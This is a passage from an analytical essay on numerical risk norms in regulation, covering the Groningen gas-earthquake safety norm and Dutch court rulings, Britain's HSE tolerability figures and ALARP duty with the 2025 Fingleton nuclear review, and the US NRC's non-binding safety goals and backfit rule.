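| The total omits falling objects | NAM had calculated this risk separately, and nobody had explained why that ruled out a usable estimate |
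| It omits indirect deaths, for example after a dike breach | The norm covers only deaths from collapsing buildings |
| It ignores the benefit of steady production and so overstates the risk | Cautious assumptions are appropriate when uncertainty is large |
| The building categories are too coarse or too favourable | Analysts can use margins or assume the worst case |

In April 2017 the regulator had also said, more broadly, that no model could predict at which production level the risk would match the norm, and that this would take a scientific breakthrough it did not expect soon. The court replied in general terms that decisions on complex matters often have to rest partly on assumptions. The minister had to weigh the gaps in knowledge and allow for them, and could not conclude from them that an assessment was impossible. This is a reasonable answer to somebody who refuses to estimate at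 all, but it leaves open what a minister should do if the worst-case estimate puts thousands of houses above the norm and the ordinary estimate puts almost none there.

The judges also rejected the test that had replaced the norm, under which the minister set production at a level where he expected no more earthquakes than in 2015. They objected that an unacceptable situation could continue under this test, and that a year without deaths is weak evidence of safety, because even in a very unsafe situation an accident may not happen.

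The court did not set a safe level of production itself. The Mining Act gives that judgement to the minister, who answers to parliament for it. But because the earthquakes affected residents' rights to life, privacy and property, the court demanded strong reasons from him. It annulled both decisions because he had:

- not taken sufficient account of the risk to people;
- not explained why the supply of gas should outweigh the objections to extraction until 2021;
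- not explained which measures could reduce the need for Groningen gas, and why he would or would not take them.

The minister had a year to decide again. If the norm really was unusable, he had to find and explain another way of taking people's safety into account.

The residents won, but production continued at 21.6 billion cubic metres. The court kept the minister's cap in force as an interim measure because annulment alone would have revived a 2007 plan that had no cap.

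### Zeerijp and the decisions that followed

On 8 January 2018, less than two months after the ruling, an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck near Zeerijp. On 1 February the regulator advised the government to cut production to 12 billion cubic metres a year as soon as possible. According to SodM's *Gevolgen voor de veiligheidsrisico's en versterkingsopgave*, the minister accepted the advice at once and at the end of March presented scenarios for phasing out production. The regulator expected the lower production and the strengthening already under way to bring every building up to the norm. Ten months earlier it had held that no model could identify a production level that met the norm.

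The phase-out also affected the strengthening programme, because fewer and weaker earthquakes lower the calculated risk for the same house. Houses could therefore come off the list without any building work. The regulator had to advise again, this time on what the phase-out meant for the programme.

Parliament amended the Mining Act in October 2018. Under new rules in force from January 2019, the minister set an operational strategy instead of approving NAM's plan, and a transitional article required him to consider users' dependence on Groningen gas. Several appellants argued that this article put supply above safety, but the court rejected that reading in *Uitspraak 201810054/1/A1* (Raad van State, 2019). It also restated the standard from its earlier rulings that precaution does not oblige the minister to refuse every uncertain risk, but that a longer approval needs stronger reasons.

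The minister's new decision covered only one year, so the court might not rule on a challenge until after the decision had expired. Provincie Groningen and other authorities therefore asked the court to hurry.

### The four questions

A minister set the Groningen norm by letter, and the Mining Act of 2015 did not prevent him from changing it the same way. His only change to the number made it ten times stricter for existing buildings. The norm weakened later, when he stopped applying it to production and the period for strengthening buildings had no firm end. Both sides went to court over his decisions. The norm was still a guidance value, but in 2017 the court ruled that he could not drop his own policy without investigating the alternatives or giving better reasons.

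It is harder to say which decisions came out differently because of the norm. The production figures mostly follow something else:

| Decision | Billion cubic metres a year | Main basis for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Minister, 2015 | 33 | Annulled by the court for lack of reasons against a lower level |
| Court, November 2015 | 27 | Interim measure |
| Minister, September 2016 | 24, more in a cold year | Enough gas for an average year, and no more earthquakes than in 2015 |
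| Minister, May 2017 | 21.6, more in a cold year | A 10% cut as earthquakes neared the warning value, and a lower estimate of the gas needed |
| Minister, November 2018 | About 19.4 in an average year | A formula linking production to temperature and demand |

In 2016 and 2017 the minister set extraction levels close to the demand that the gas network operator had calculated for an average year, and the court found that he had used that demand as a floor. He cut extraction in May 2017, when the number of earthquakes around Loppersum reached 0.22 per square kilometre, close to the warning value of 0.25. He also cited the inability to establish compliance with the norm, but the measurable warning value prompted the advice to cut.

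The November 2015 ruling best shows what the norm added in court, because it concerned decisions that the minister had taken before he adopted the norm. The judges annulled those decisions because he had not explained why production could not go below 33 billion cubic metres. They also lowered the cap, which they did not do in 2017. The duty to give reasons, backed by residents' fundamental rights, was therefore enough to overturn a decision without the norm. In 2017 the judges could use the norm to make a more specific objection, that the minister had ignored his own test.

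The Zeerijp earthquake probably determined the timing of the decision to phase out production, which came soon after it. The court had already ordered the minister to consider ways of reducing demand, such as a nitrogen plant that could convert other gas and save five to seven billion cubic metres a year, but it gave him until November 2018. The regulator's advice to cut production to 12 billion cubic metres was based partly on the norm. Even so, the decision for 2018–19 allowed NAM to produce as much as was needed to maintain supply, which in an average year was over seven billion more than the regulator had advised.

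## Britain's tolerability figures and the duty behind them

The British duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which protects workers and other people affected by an employer's work. An employer who breaches the duty commits a criminal offence. The Act contains no figure for an acceptable risk of death. The British figures (one in 1,000 a year for workers, one in 10,000 for the public, one in a million as "broadly acceptable") come from documents in which HSE explained how it makes its own decisions.

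### From a reactor inquiry to a general framework

The figures go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. HSE responded in 1988 with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the approach to all the work hazards it regulates.

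HSE draws the framework as a triangle with three regions. Risks at the top are unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Risks at the bottom are broadly acceptable. The tolerable region is in between, where people put up with a risk for its benefits, provided it has been assessed, is kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and is reviewed periodically.

| Boundary | Figure | What HSE does |
|---|---|---|
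| Unacceptable for workers | Yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 | Rules the activity out unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Unacceptable for the public | Above one in 10,000 | The same |
| Unacceptable for a major industrial site | An accident killing 50 or more people, at a frequency above one in 5,000 a year | Regards the risk as intolerable |
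| Broadly acceptable, for workers and the public | Below one in a million | Does not usually ask for more, though the duty continues |

HSE called the figures "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and said it did not intend them as "rigid benchmarks to be complied with in all circumstances". All the figures are therefore guidance values, and the lowest one also works as a screening value for deciding where inspectors spend their time.

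HSE justified the one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, which averages about one in a hundred a year over a lifetime, or 10,000 times higher. The upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. The figure for 50 deaths comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations were clustered close to housing. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE then made that level of risk a general criterion.

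For 50 deaths, the Dutch orientation value is one in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British figure. But the British figure marks the point at which a site's risk becomes intolerable, and the operator must still reduce the risk well below it. If Ale was right that the two countries ended up with similar levels of risk, something other than the British figure must have closed most of that gap.

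### How seldom the limits decide anything

HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was one in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, one in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and one in 21,438 in construction. The highest of these rates is about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. A small group can face a much higher risk than the average, but the limit did not force these industries as a whole to reduce risk.

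HSE also gave examples of risks that the law does not tolerate at all, and none of the prohibitions was based on a calculated probability. Regulations ban 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, and pottery glazes high in soluble lead, because employers can use safer substitutes. Another rule bars people under 18 from lead smelting, largely because of public concern.

HSE can take enforcement action even when a risk is below one in a million. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was about one in 1.5 million, within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks on heating systems, because their tenants, often young people, faced an above-average risk.

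For most hazards, HSE expects employers to follow established good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one however briefly people use it, even though brief use lowers the calculated risk.

Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003), in *Application of Risk-Based Strategies to Workers' Health and Safety Protection*, examined the idea of importing Britain's numeric criteria into Dutch worker safety. A country that copied only the limit of one in 1,000 would get a number that British industry already met by a wide margin, without the duty that pushes risks below it. HSE had warned in 2001 that anyone copying its approach should recognise that HSE applies it in a different context.

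### Weighing cost against risk

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the 1974 Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that a court weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The employer escapes the duty only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. The Coal Board had not shown this and lost.

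HSE's conventions make it possible to quantify this test. In 2001 it valued preventing one death at about £1 million. This figure represents what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their own risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports a nuclear industry rule of thumb for the degree of disproportion. An operator may refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit at the upper boundary of the tolerable region, or more than its benefit at the lower boundary.

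Suppose that 50 workers each face a risk of one in 1,000 a year, and that a new enclosure with a life of 20 years would halve it:

1. Each worker's risk falls by one in 2,000 a year.
2. Over 20 years the enclosure prevents 50 × 20 × 1/2,000 = 0.5 deaths.
3. At £1 million per death, the benefit is £500,000.
4. With a factor of ten, the employer must buy the enclosure unless it costs more than £5 million.

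A £2 million enclosure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost four times the value of its benefits, but under the gross disproportion test the employer has to install it. HSE does not consider whether the employer can afford it.

Suppose the same 50 workers start with an annual risk of death of one in a million. Halving that risk prevents 0.0005 deaths over 20 years, a benefit valued at £500. With a factor of one, the employer can refuse the £2 million enclosure but must still make a £300 improvement that has the same effect. The duty therefore requires very little of employers in the broadly acceptable region.

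Several choices in the calculation change the answer. HSE doubled the value of preventing a death if the cause was cancer, which would raise the £5 million to £10 million. It also discounted future costs and benefits, which in the first case would reduce the benefit from £500,000 to about £410,000. The risk estimate is a larger problem, because the Danish EPA found that competent teams can differ by a factor of 100, which would outweigh the factor of ten. HSE did not set a fixed factor in 2001 and said that the bias towards safety "has to be argued in the light of all the circumstances". According to Fingleton, most ALARP assessments in the nuclear sector rest on qualitative arguments in any case.

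### The duty in court

The European Commission challenged the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05). A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure the safety of their workers. The Commission read it as making employers responsible for any harm at work, except harm from unforeseeable or exceptional events, and argued that the British phrase unlawfully weakened this responsibility. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007, leaving the duty unchanged. It held that the directive does not impose liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive.

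In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), knitting workers with hearing damage sued their employers under the Factories Act 1961, which used the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", as the 1974 Act. The noise had mostly been between 85 and 90 decibels, and an official code of practice from 1972 had treated 90 as the limit. A majority of the Supreme Court found for the employers, in large part because of the code. Employers could thus rely on a non-binding limit if they had stayed within it, at least until they had reason to know it was inadequate.

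Lord Mance, one of the majority, also called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", since the Act requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. According to Fingleton, lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. Earlier judgments are also inconsistent. In some cases judges asked whether a precaution was disproportionate, and in others whether it was grossly disproportionate.

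None of the three cases was decided on a tolerability figure, and Fingleton's discussion of the case law cites no judgment that was. Such a judgment is unlikely because the court asks what more the employer could reasonably have done. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the risk was above one in 10,000, and an employer cannot win simply by proving that it was below. The 90 decibels in *Baker* mattered because they were evidence of what a reasonable employer would do, and a calculated risk of death is much weaker evidence of that.

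### Levels and objectives at nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a division of HSE until 2013, has developed the tolerability figures into nine more detailed numerical targets, published in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, at the edge of the unacceptable region, and a Basic Safety Objective, at the edge of the broadly acceptable one. Nobody may run a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case, the document in which the operator shows that the plant is safe. Inspectors judge safety cases against the principles.

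Two of the Basic Safety Levels are also legal limits, set by the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017. They concern the radiation dose in normal operation, in millisieverts (mSv). Radiation protection assumes that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5% to a person's risk of dying of cancer and that this holds proportionally down to the smallest dose. This assumption, the linear no-threshold model, turns each dose into a risk:

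| Yearly dose | Status | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv, workers | Legal limit and Basic Safety Level | One in 1,000 |
| 1 mSv, public | Legal limit and Basic Safety Level | One in 20,000 |
| 1 mSv, workers exposed to radiation | Basic Safety Objective | One in 20,000 |
| 0.02 mSv, people off the site | Basic Safety Objective | One in a million |

The legal limit for workers therefore corresponds exactly to HSE's tolerability limit. But the law limits the dose, which instruments can measure, and leaves the probability of death to guidance. ONR calls a fixed dose limit a prescriptive duty, unlike the goal-based duty in the 1974 Act.

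Other British rules follow the same pattern. In 2001 employers had to keep workers' exposure to certain dangerous substances below a maximum concentration in the air, and reduce it further where reasonably practicable. Regulators set each maximum at the level that could reasonably be achieved by the industry that found exposure hardest to control.

Reactor siting is another example. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains that planning policy uses a pass-or-fail test of how many people live near a proposed reactor. Planners count the population in rings out to 30 kilometres, give more weight to people who live closer, and compare the result with benchmarks equivalent to 1,000 people per square kilometre all round the site and 5,000 in any 30-degree slice. The government kept the test in its new policy statement of December 2025, although the nuclear industry dislikes it.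 Britain seems willing to give a number firm effect when it limits something that people can measure or count.

An operator whose risk exceeds a Basic Safety Level that is not a legal limit may continue only by showing that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term, and must have a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as possible. Otherwise, ONR will consider shutting the facility down. Inspectors use the Basic Safety Objectives to decide when to stop looking for improvements. Operators must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which may mean going beyond the objectives or stopping short of them.

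In 2006 the regulator lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, and noted that its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. It did this without a legal requirement or an accident to prompt it. The British objectives became stricter as the industry improved, whereas the Dutch calculation became more lenient.

### The complaint of 2025

In February 2025 the government announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, later led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. Its final report, in November, described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blamed regulation for much of the industry's decline. Fingleton argued that regulators and operators had come to stress "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", so the ALARP principle sometimes worked as a ratchet.

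Fingleton's main numerical example was the objective of 0.02 mSv for people off the site. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. Defenders of the objective replied that inspectors use it only to decide when to leave a subject alone. Fingleton answered that inspectors and operators treat the objectives as targets because ONR describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations".

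He also compared the British objectives with the dose constraints that other countries use for planning, typically between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv a year for the public. The comparison isn't quite fair. A dose constraint caps what a designer may plan for, and the designer must still reduce doses below it where that is reasonable. An objective is the level below which the regulator stops pressing for further reductions. A country could therefore have a looser constraint than Britain's objective and still have similar doses.

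The report's case studies concern inspectors' expectations more than numbers:

- The designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor had placed its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is normal for the type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One of the alternatives would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.
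- The same designers added costly filters to the ventilation, for a benefit of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.
- The Atomic Weapons Establishment insisted on proportionate earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

The report does not cite the evidence for these cases, so outsiders cannot easily check them. If they are accurate, they support the complaint about culture better than the one about figures. The ramp dispute was about what counts as good practice, and the third case shows that an operator who argued could win under existing law.

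### Proposals to move the numbers and the duty

Fingleton wanted the government to decide what level of nuclear risk is tolerable, on the ground that this is a judgement about how society values benefits and risks. HSE and ONR had made it because ministers had not. He proposed three changes:

- The government would define tolerability for the nuclear sector, and direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".
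- Regulators would review their numerical targets to match the new definitions and international levels.
- Regulations under the 1974 Act would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The test would cover the hazard, its likelihood and scale, the cost, official guidance, and whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The direction would turn the lowest figure from a guidance value into a presumptive benchmark that constrains the regulator. Fingleton had considered going further, with a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which the law would treat a risk as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that the regulator could override with reasons. An inspector who wanted a cheap improvement at a plant below the benchmark, as HSE did with gas heating, would then need strong and compelling reasons for it.

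The proportionality test would affect risks well above that line. In the example of the 50 workers, the employer would no longer have to buy the £2 million enclosure if "proportionate" meant that the cost should not exceed the benefit. The proposed wording doesn't set that rule, because it doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets. It does let the value of the activity count against a precaution, whereas the ALARP principle does not explicitly include wider benefits to society. Some of the pressure for the change came from lawyers. The law firm Burges Salmon welcomed the recommendation in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* and described it as substantively identical to the test the firm had submitted to the taskforce.

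### Accepted in principle, and mostly still to come

The Chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle at the 2025 Budget. In March 2026, the UK government published its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), and promised to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation. It also promised an expert panel to examine how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework and to consider the proposed direction to ONR, reporting by June 2026. The panel's remit excluded HSE's framework and figures, the legal dose limits and the linear no-threshold model. The panel could therefore change what "broadly acceptable" means at reactors, but not at other sites such as chemical plants.

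The government's answer was less clear about gross disproportion. In the main text, it promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would keep the test. In an annex, it promises regulations that clarify the "legal definition of proportionality", with regard to Fingleton's wording, which would replace the test. The government also undertook not to reduce the protection of workers and the public. That is hard to reconcile with a real change of test, because a new test would save little unless it let employers refuse measures that the old one required, which would reduce protection somewhere.

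*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, raised a different concern, about how far the reforms would change the legal framework for nuclear safety and how much they would harm administrative law and the independence of regulators. Non-binding figures are vulnerable here because HSE and ONR set them without legislation, so ministers could redefine them for the nuclear sector by direction, without a vote on a new limit. But Fingleton reasonably argues that elected ministers should answer for a judgement about acceptable deaths.

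The first effects came before any change in the law. A witness told a House of Commons committee that people in the industry had begun to ask what each measure meant in light of the Fingleton report, and that risk aversion was starting to ease. This is only one witness's testimony, but it fits the earlier pattern of officials and operators following documents that did not bind them.

The formal changes were slower. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR had meanwhile issued a policy stressing that good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law. It had also consulted on new safety assessment principles until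 18 September, with the final version due in December 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The review covers some of the Basic Safety Objectives, including those for radiation doses to workers and the public.

ONR and the Environment Agency sent the Chancellor their reform plans in September. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes new guidance, forums and working arrangements, and reports that ONR was still "supporting government proposals" for a commission to settle disputes between regulators. In late November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the target and described delay as a concern. None of these accounts reports new regulations on proportionality, so the 1974 duty, with its unsettled case law, still governed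 British workplaces.

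## The US nuclear safety goals as non-binding policy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires American reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the definition of adequate protection to the regulator, which since 1974 has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1986 the NRC published safety goals, with figures for how small the risk from a reactor should be, but in a policy statement, not a regulation. Five commissioners decide the agency's policy, and its staff proposes it and carries it out. Commissioners and staff have not always agreed about the safety goals.

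### From a limit and a goal to a goal alone

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers had no method for calculating the risk of a reactor accident. They assumed a set of severe accidents, required plants to withstand them, and relied on several layers of protection in case one failed. The Reactor Safety Study introduced a method for calculating the risk in 1975. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain more clearly how safe reactors ought to be.

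The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, credits the first set of trial goals to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the experts who review reactor safety for the agency. In October 1980 the committee proposed an upper limit for each kind of risk, above which the NRC would not accept a plant, and a lower figure as the goal. For cancer deaths across society, it started from estimates that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of electricity from a reactor, the committee set the upper limit at ten deaths and the goal at fewer than two. The British regulator later adopted the same two-level structure.

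The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, also proposed numbers in 1981, but it wanted the NRC to use risk calculations to interpret general requirements, not as a licence condition for individual plants. The NRC's eventual policy was closer to this proposal than to the committee's pair of limits.

In 1983 the commissioners adopted a set of goals for a two-year trial. During the trial the staff could not use them in licensing, and nobody could argue about them in the Commission's hearings. Compliance with the existing regulations remained the only basis for a licence. In 1985 the staff compared a few earlier decisions with the goals and found the decisions generally consistent with them, but cautioned that this depended on how one applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. The Commission issued the final Policy Statement in August 1986.

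| | Advisory committee, 1980 | Trial policy, 1983 | Policy Statement, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | One for each risk | None | None |
| Risk to people nearby | A limit and a goal for early death and for cancer | 0.1% of their other accident or cancer risk | The same, with cancer averaged over 10 miles instead of 50 |
| Deaths across society | A limit and a goal per unit of electricity | A comparison, in words, with other ways of generating electricity | The same |
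| Core melt | A goal of one in 10,000 a year, with a limit above it | One in 10,000 a year | A stated aim that severe core damage will not occur |
| Cost test | $1 million per cancer death avoided, $5 million per early death | $1,000 per person-rem avoided, for plants that miss a goal | None |

A person-rem is a dose of one rem, a hundredth of a sievert, to one person.

### What 0.1% means in numbers

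The Policy Statement has two goals in words. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity. The quantitative health objectives are the figures by which the NRC judges whether reactors meet these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents.
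- For the population within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

An average American's risk of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the 0.1% goal for accidental deaths works out to 5 in ten million a year. The risk of dying of cancer is about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the goal for cancer deaths is 2 in a million. The British "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million falls between the two. The commissioners chose 0.1% so that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

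These figures are hard to use for a single plant, because analysts have to trace an accident from the reactor to the deaths it causes among people living nearby. The NRC therefore uses two events that come earlier in an accident as substitutes. One is core damage, at one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the other is a large early release, at one in 100,000, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have evacuated. A plant that meets the first figure also meets the second if its containment fails early in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents.

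One can check how well the stand-ins match the objectives by dividing one figure by the other:

1. The objective for early death is 5 in ten million a year. Divided by a release frequency of one in 100,000, this gives 5%. The release figure is strict enough as long as a large early release would kill no more than 5% of the people within a mile.
2. The objective for cancer is 2 in a million a year. Divided by a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000, this gives 2%. The core-damage figure is strict enough as long as an average core-damage accident adds no more than 2% to the cancer risk of people within ten miles.

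At the risk of 5% per sievert used for the British dose limits, an added risk of 2% corresponds to an average dose of 400 mSv, about 150 times what an average person in Britain receives in a year. An accident would rarely give everybody within ten miles that much, because the containment usually holds back most of the material. The core-damage figure is therefore stricter than the cancer objective for most plants, as the NRC's staff acknowledged in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000). The figure also predates the objective, since the advisory committee proposed it in 1980.

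The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the stand-ins as objectives for light-water reactors, the type used in the American fleet. For other designs, an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 compares a plant's risk directly with the two health figures.

### Adequate protection and the question of cost

The legal standard for a reactor is still adequate protection, and the safety goals do not define it. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations. The advisory committee accepted this for individual plants, but argued in 1989 that the test of the regulations themselves should be whether plants as a class meet the safety goals.

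The courts had to decide what the standard means for backfits, the NRC's term for changes it requires at plants it has already licensed. A 1970 rule let the agency order a backfit if it would provide substantial additional protection. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the rule had not required the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement, while an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC added the condition that a backfit's benefit must justify its cost.

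The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It argued that the Act never allows the NRC to consider cost in ordering backfits. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the court rejected this argument but annulled the rule anyway. It read the Act as creating two tiers:

- The NRC must ensure adequate protection at every plant. It may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, or when it enforces it.
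- The NRC may demand more than adequate protection. It does not have to, so it may weigh the cost if it does.

The NRC had told the court that it would ignore cost when enforcing the adequate protection standard, but would consider it before making the standard stricter. The judges held that the Act forbids considering cost in either case. They also said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, so a plant can meet the standard and still be made safer.

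The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to match the ruling, and the group sued again, arguing that the rule needed "objective criteria" to separate changes necessary for adequate protection from changes that go beyond it. The group feared that without such criteria, the NRC could let cost influence its decisions by classifying a necessary change as optional. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the court upheld the rule without the criteria but left the group free to challenge particular uses of it. The NRC could therefore keep deciding what adequate protection requires without publishing criteria for it.

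In June 1990 the commissioners explained to the staff why they would not use the health objectives as the line for adequate protection. They called adequate protection a "case by case finding" for a particular plant and site, and said the uncertainties in the calculations were still too large for the objectives to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". They told the staff to use the goals to judge regulations in general, not to license a specific plant. They also noted that a sample of plants did better than the objectives required, which might or might not mean the regulations were too cautious.

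The 1987 ruling gives another reason for keeping the objectives out of the regulations, although the commissioners did not mention it in their instructions. If they had made the objectives part of adequate protection, they would have had to order improvements at every plant whose calculated risk exceeded them, regardless of cost, even though they did not fully trust the calculations.

### How the goals gained force

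In 1990 the commissioners also told the staff that the goals define "how safe is safe enough" and should guide "how far to go" when proposing safety improvements. This gave the goals a practical role under the backfit rule. When the advisory committee suggested in 1998 that the NRC might again pair each goal with an upper limit, the staff replied that the rule already divided proposed changes into three groups:

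| Proposed change to a licensed plant | What the NRC does | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for adequate protection | Must order it | No |
| Not necessary for that, but a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost | Can order it | Yes |
| Any other improvement in safety | Cannot order it | The change fails for lack of a substantial gain or because it costs too much |

Separate exceptions cover changes that bring a plant into compliance with its licence or the existing rules.

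The staff normally use the safety goals to decide whether a gain is "substantial". Under guidelines from 1995, they estimate how much a proposed requirement would reduce the frequency of core damage, and how likely the containment is to fail early if the core is damaged. A reduction in core damage frequency of one in 10,000 a year or more is clearly substantial. A proposal that passes this screen goes on to a cost-benefit analysis, while one that fails normally goes no further unless a senior manager decides that the criteria do not apply.

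If a plant's core-damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 a year, half the benchmark, even making core damage impossible would not reduce it by one in 10,000. A smaller reduction may still count as substantial, but the safer a plant already is, the harder it is for the NRC to require further improvements. For measures beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show that the gain is substantial and worth the cost, whereas under the ALARP duty British operators have to justify leaving a measure out. Fingleton's proposed direction to ONR would move Britain towards the American position.

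Plant owners can also use the figures when they propose changes. Since the late 1990s the NRC has judged many such requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174, which uses core damage and large early release instead of the health objectives. If a plant's core-damage frequency is above one in 10,000, or its release frequency is above one in 100,000, the NRC expects changes to reduce the risk or leave it the same. A plant below both figures has more room to ask for a change that slightly increases the risk, such as testing a pump less often. The guide has other conditions, including that the plant must keep several layers of protection, so the NRC does not decide a request on the figures alone.

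At a public workshop in 1999, both the industry and its critics treated the goals as having practical consequences. A representative of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted the risk calculations and worried that the NRC would use revised goals to relax regulations. Industry representatives opposed making the core-damage figure a main goal because that would create a much stricter goal.

### Filters for the vents

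The best-known test of the goals came after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The reactors that melted down there were boiling-water reactors, and the United States had 31 with similar containments, known as Mark I and Mark II. If the core of such a reactor melts, steam and hydrogen can raise the pressure until the containment fails. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but the gas carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap much of that material.

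In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of these reactors to install reliable vents. In November the staff set out options for going further. Owners could strengthen the vents to work after a core had melted, add filters, or choose their own way to meet performance objectives set by the NRC. The staff recommended filters, arguing that they offered "the most regulatory certainty and the timeliest implementation", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*. *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, an account by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reports that the staff wanted the filters in place by the end of 2017 and that most European reactors had had them for many years.

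Filters were a poor fit for the NRC's screen because they start to work only after the core has been damaged, so they do not reduce the frequency of core damage. The staff based their recommendation on both quantitative and qualitative factors, as Pilgrim Watch, a local group that supported filters, emphasised. The advisory committee preferred the performance-based option.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the numbers alone might not support a filter, and what they leave out:

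1. Suppose 200,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor, and each faces a risk of one in ten million a year of dying of cancer because of an accident there. This is a twentieth of the health objective.
2. If a filter removed the whole risk for the remaining 25 years of the plant's life, it would prevent 200,000 × 25 / 10,000,000 = 0.5 deaths.
3. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life. At the NRC's 1983 value of $1,000 per person-rem, a life is worth $10 million, so the filter is worth $5 million.
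4. If the filter costs $15 million, it fails the cost test.

Now suppose that a million people live within ten miles. The filter would prevent 2.5 deaths and be worth $25 million, so it would pass. But each person's risk would still be a twentieth of the objective, because the health objectives measure individual risk, regardless of how many people face it. A proposal can therefore be worth its cost at a plant already far below the goal, and the staff will miss it if they stop at the goal.

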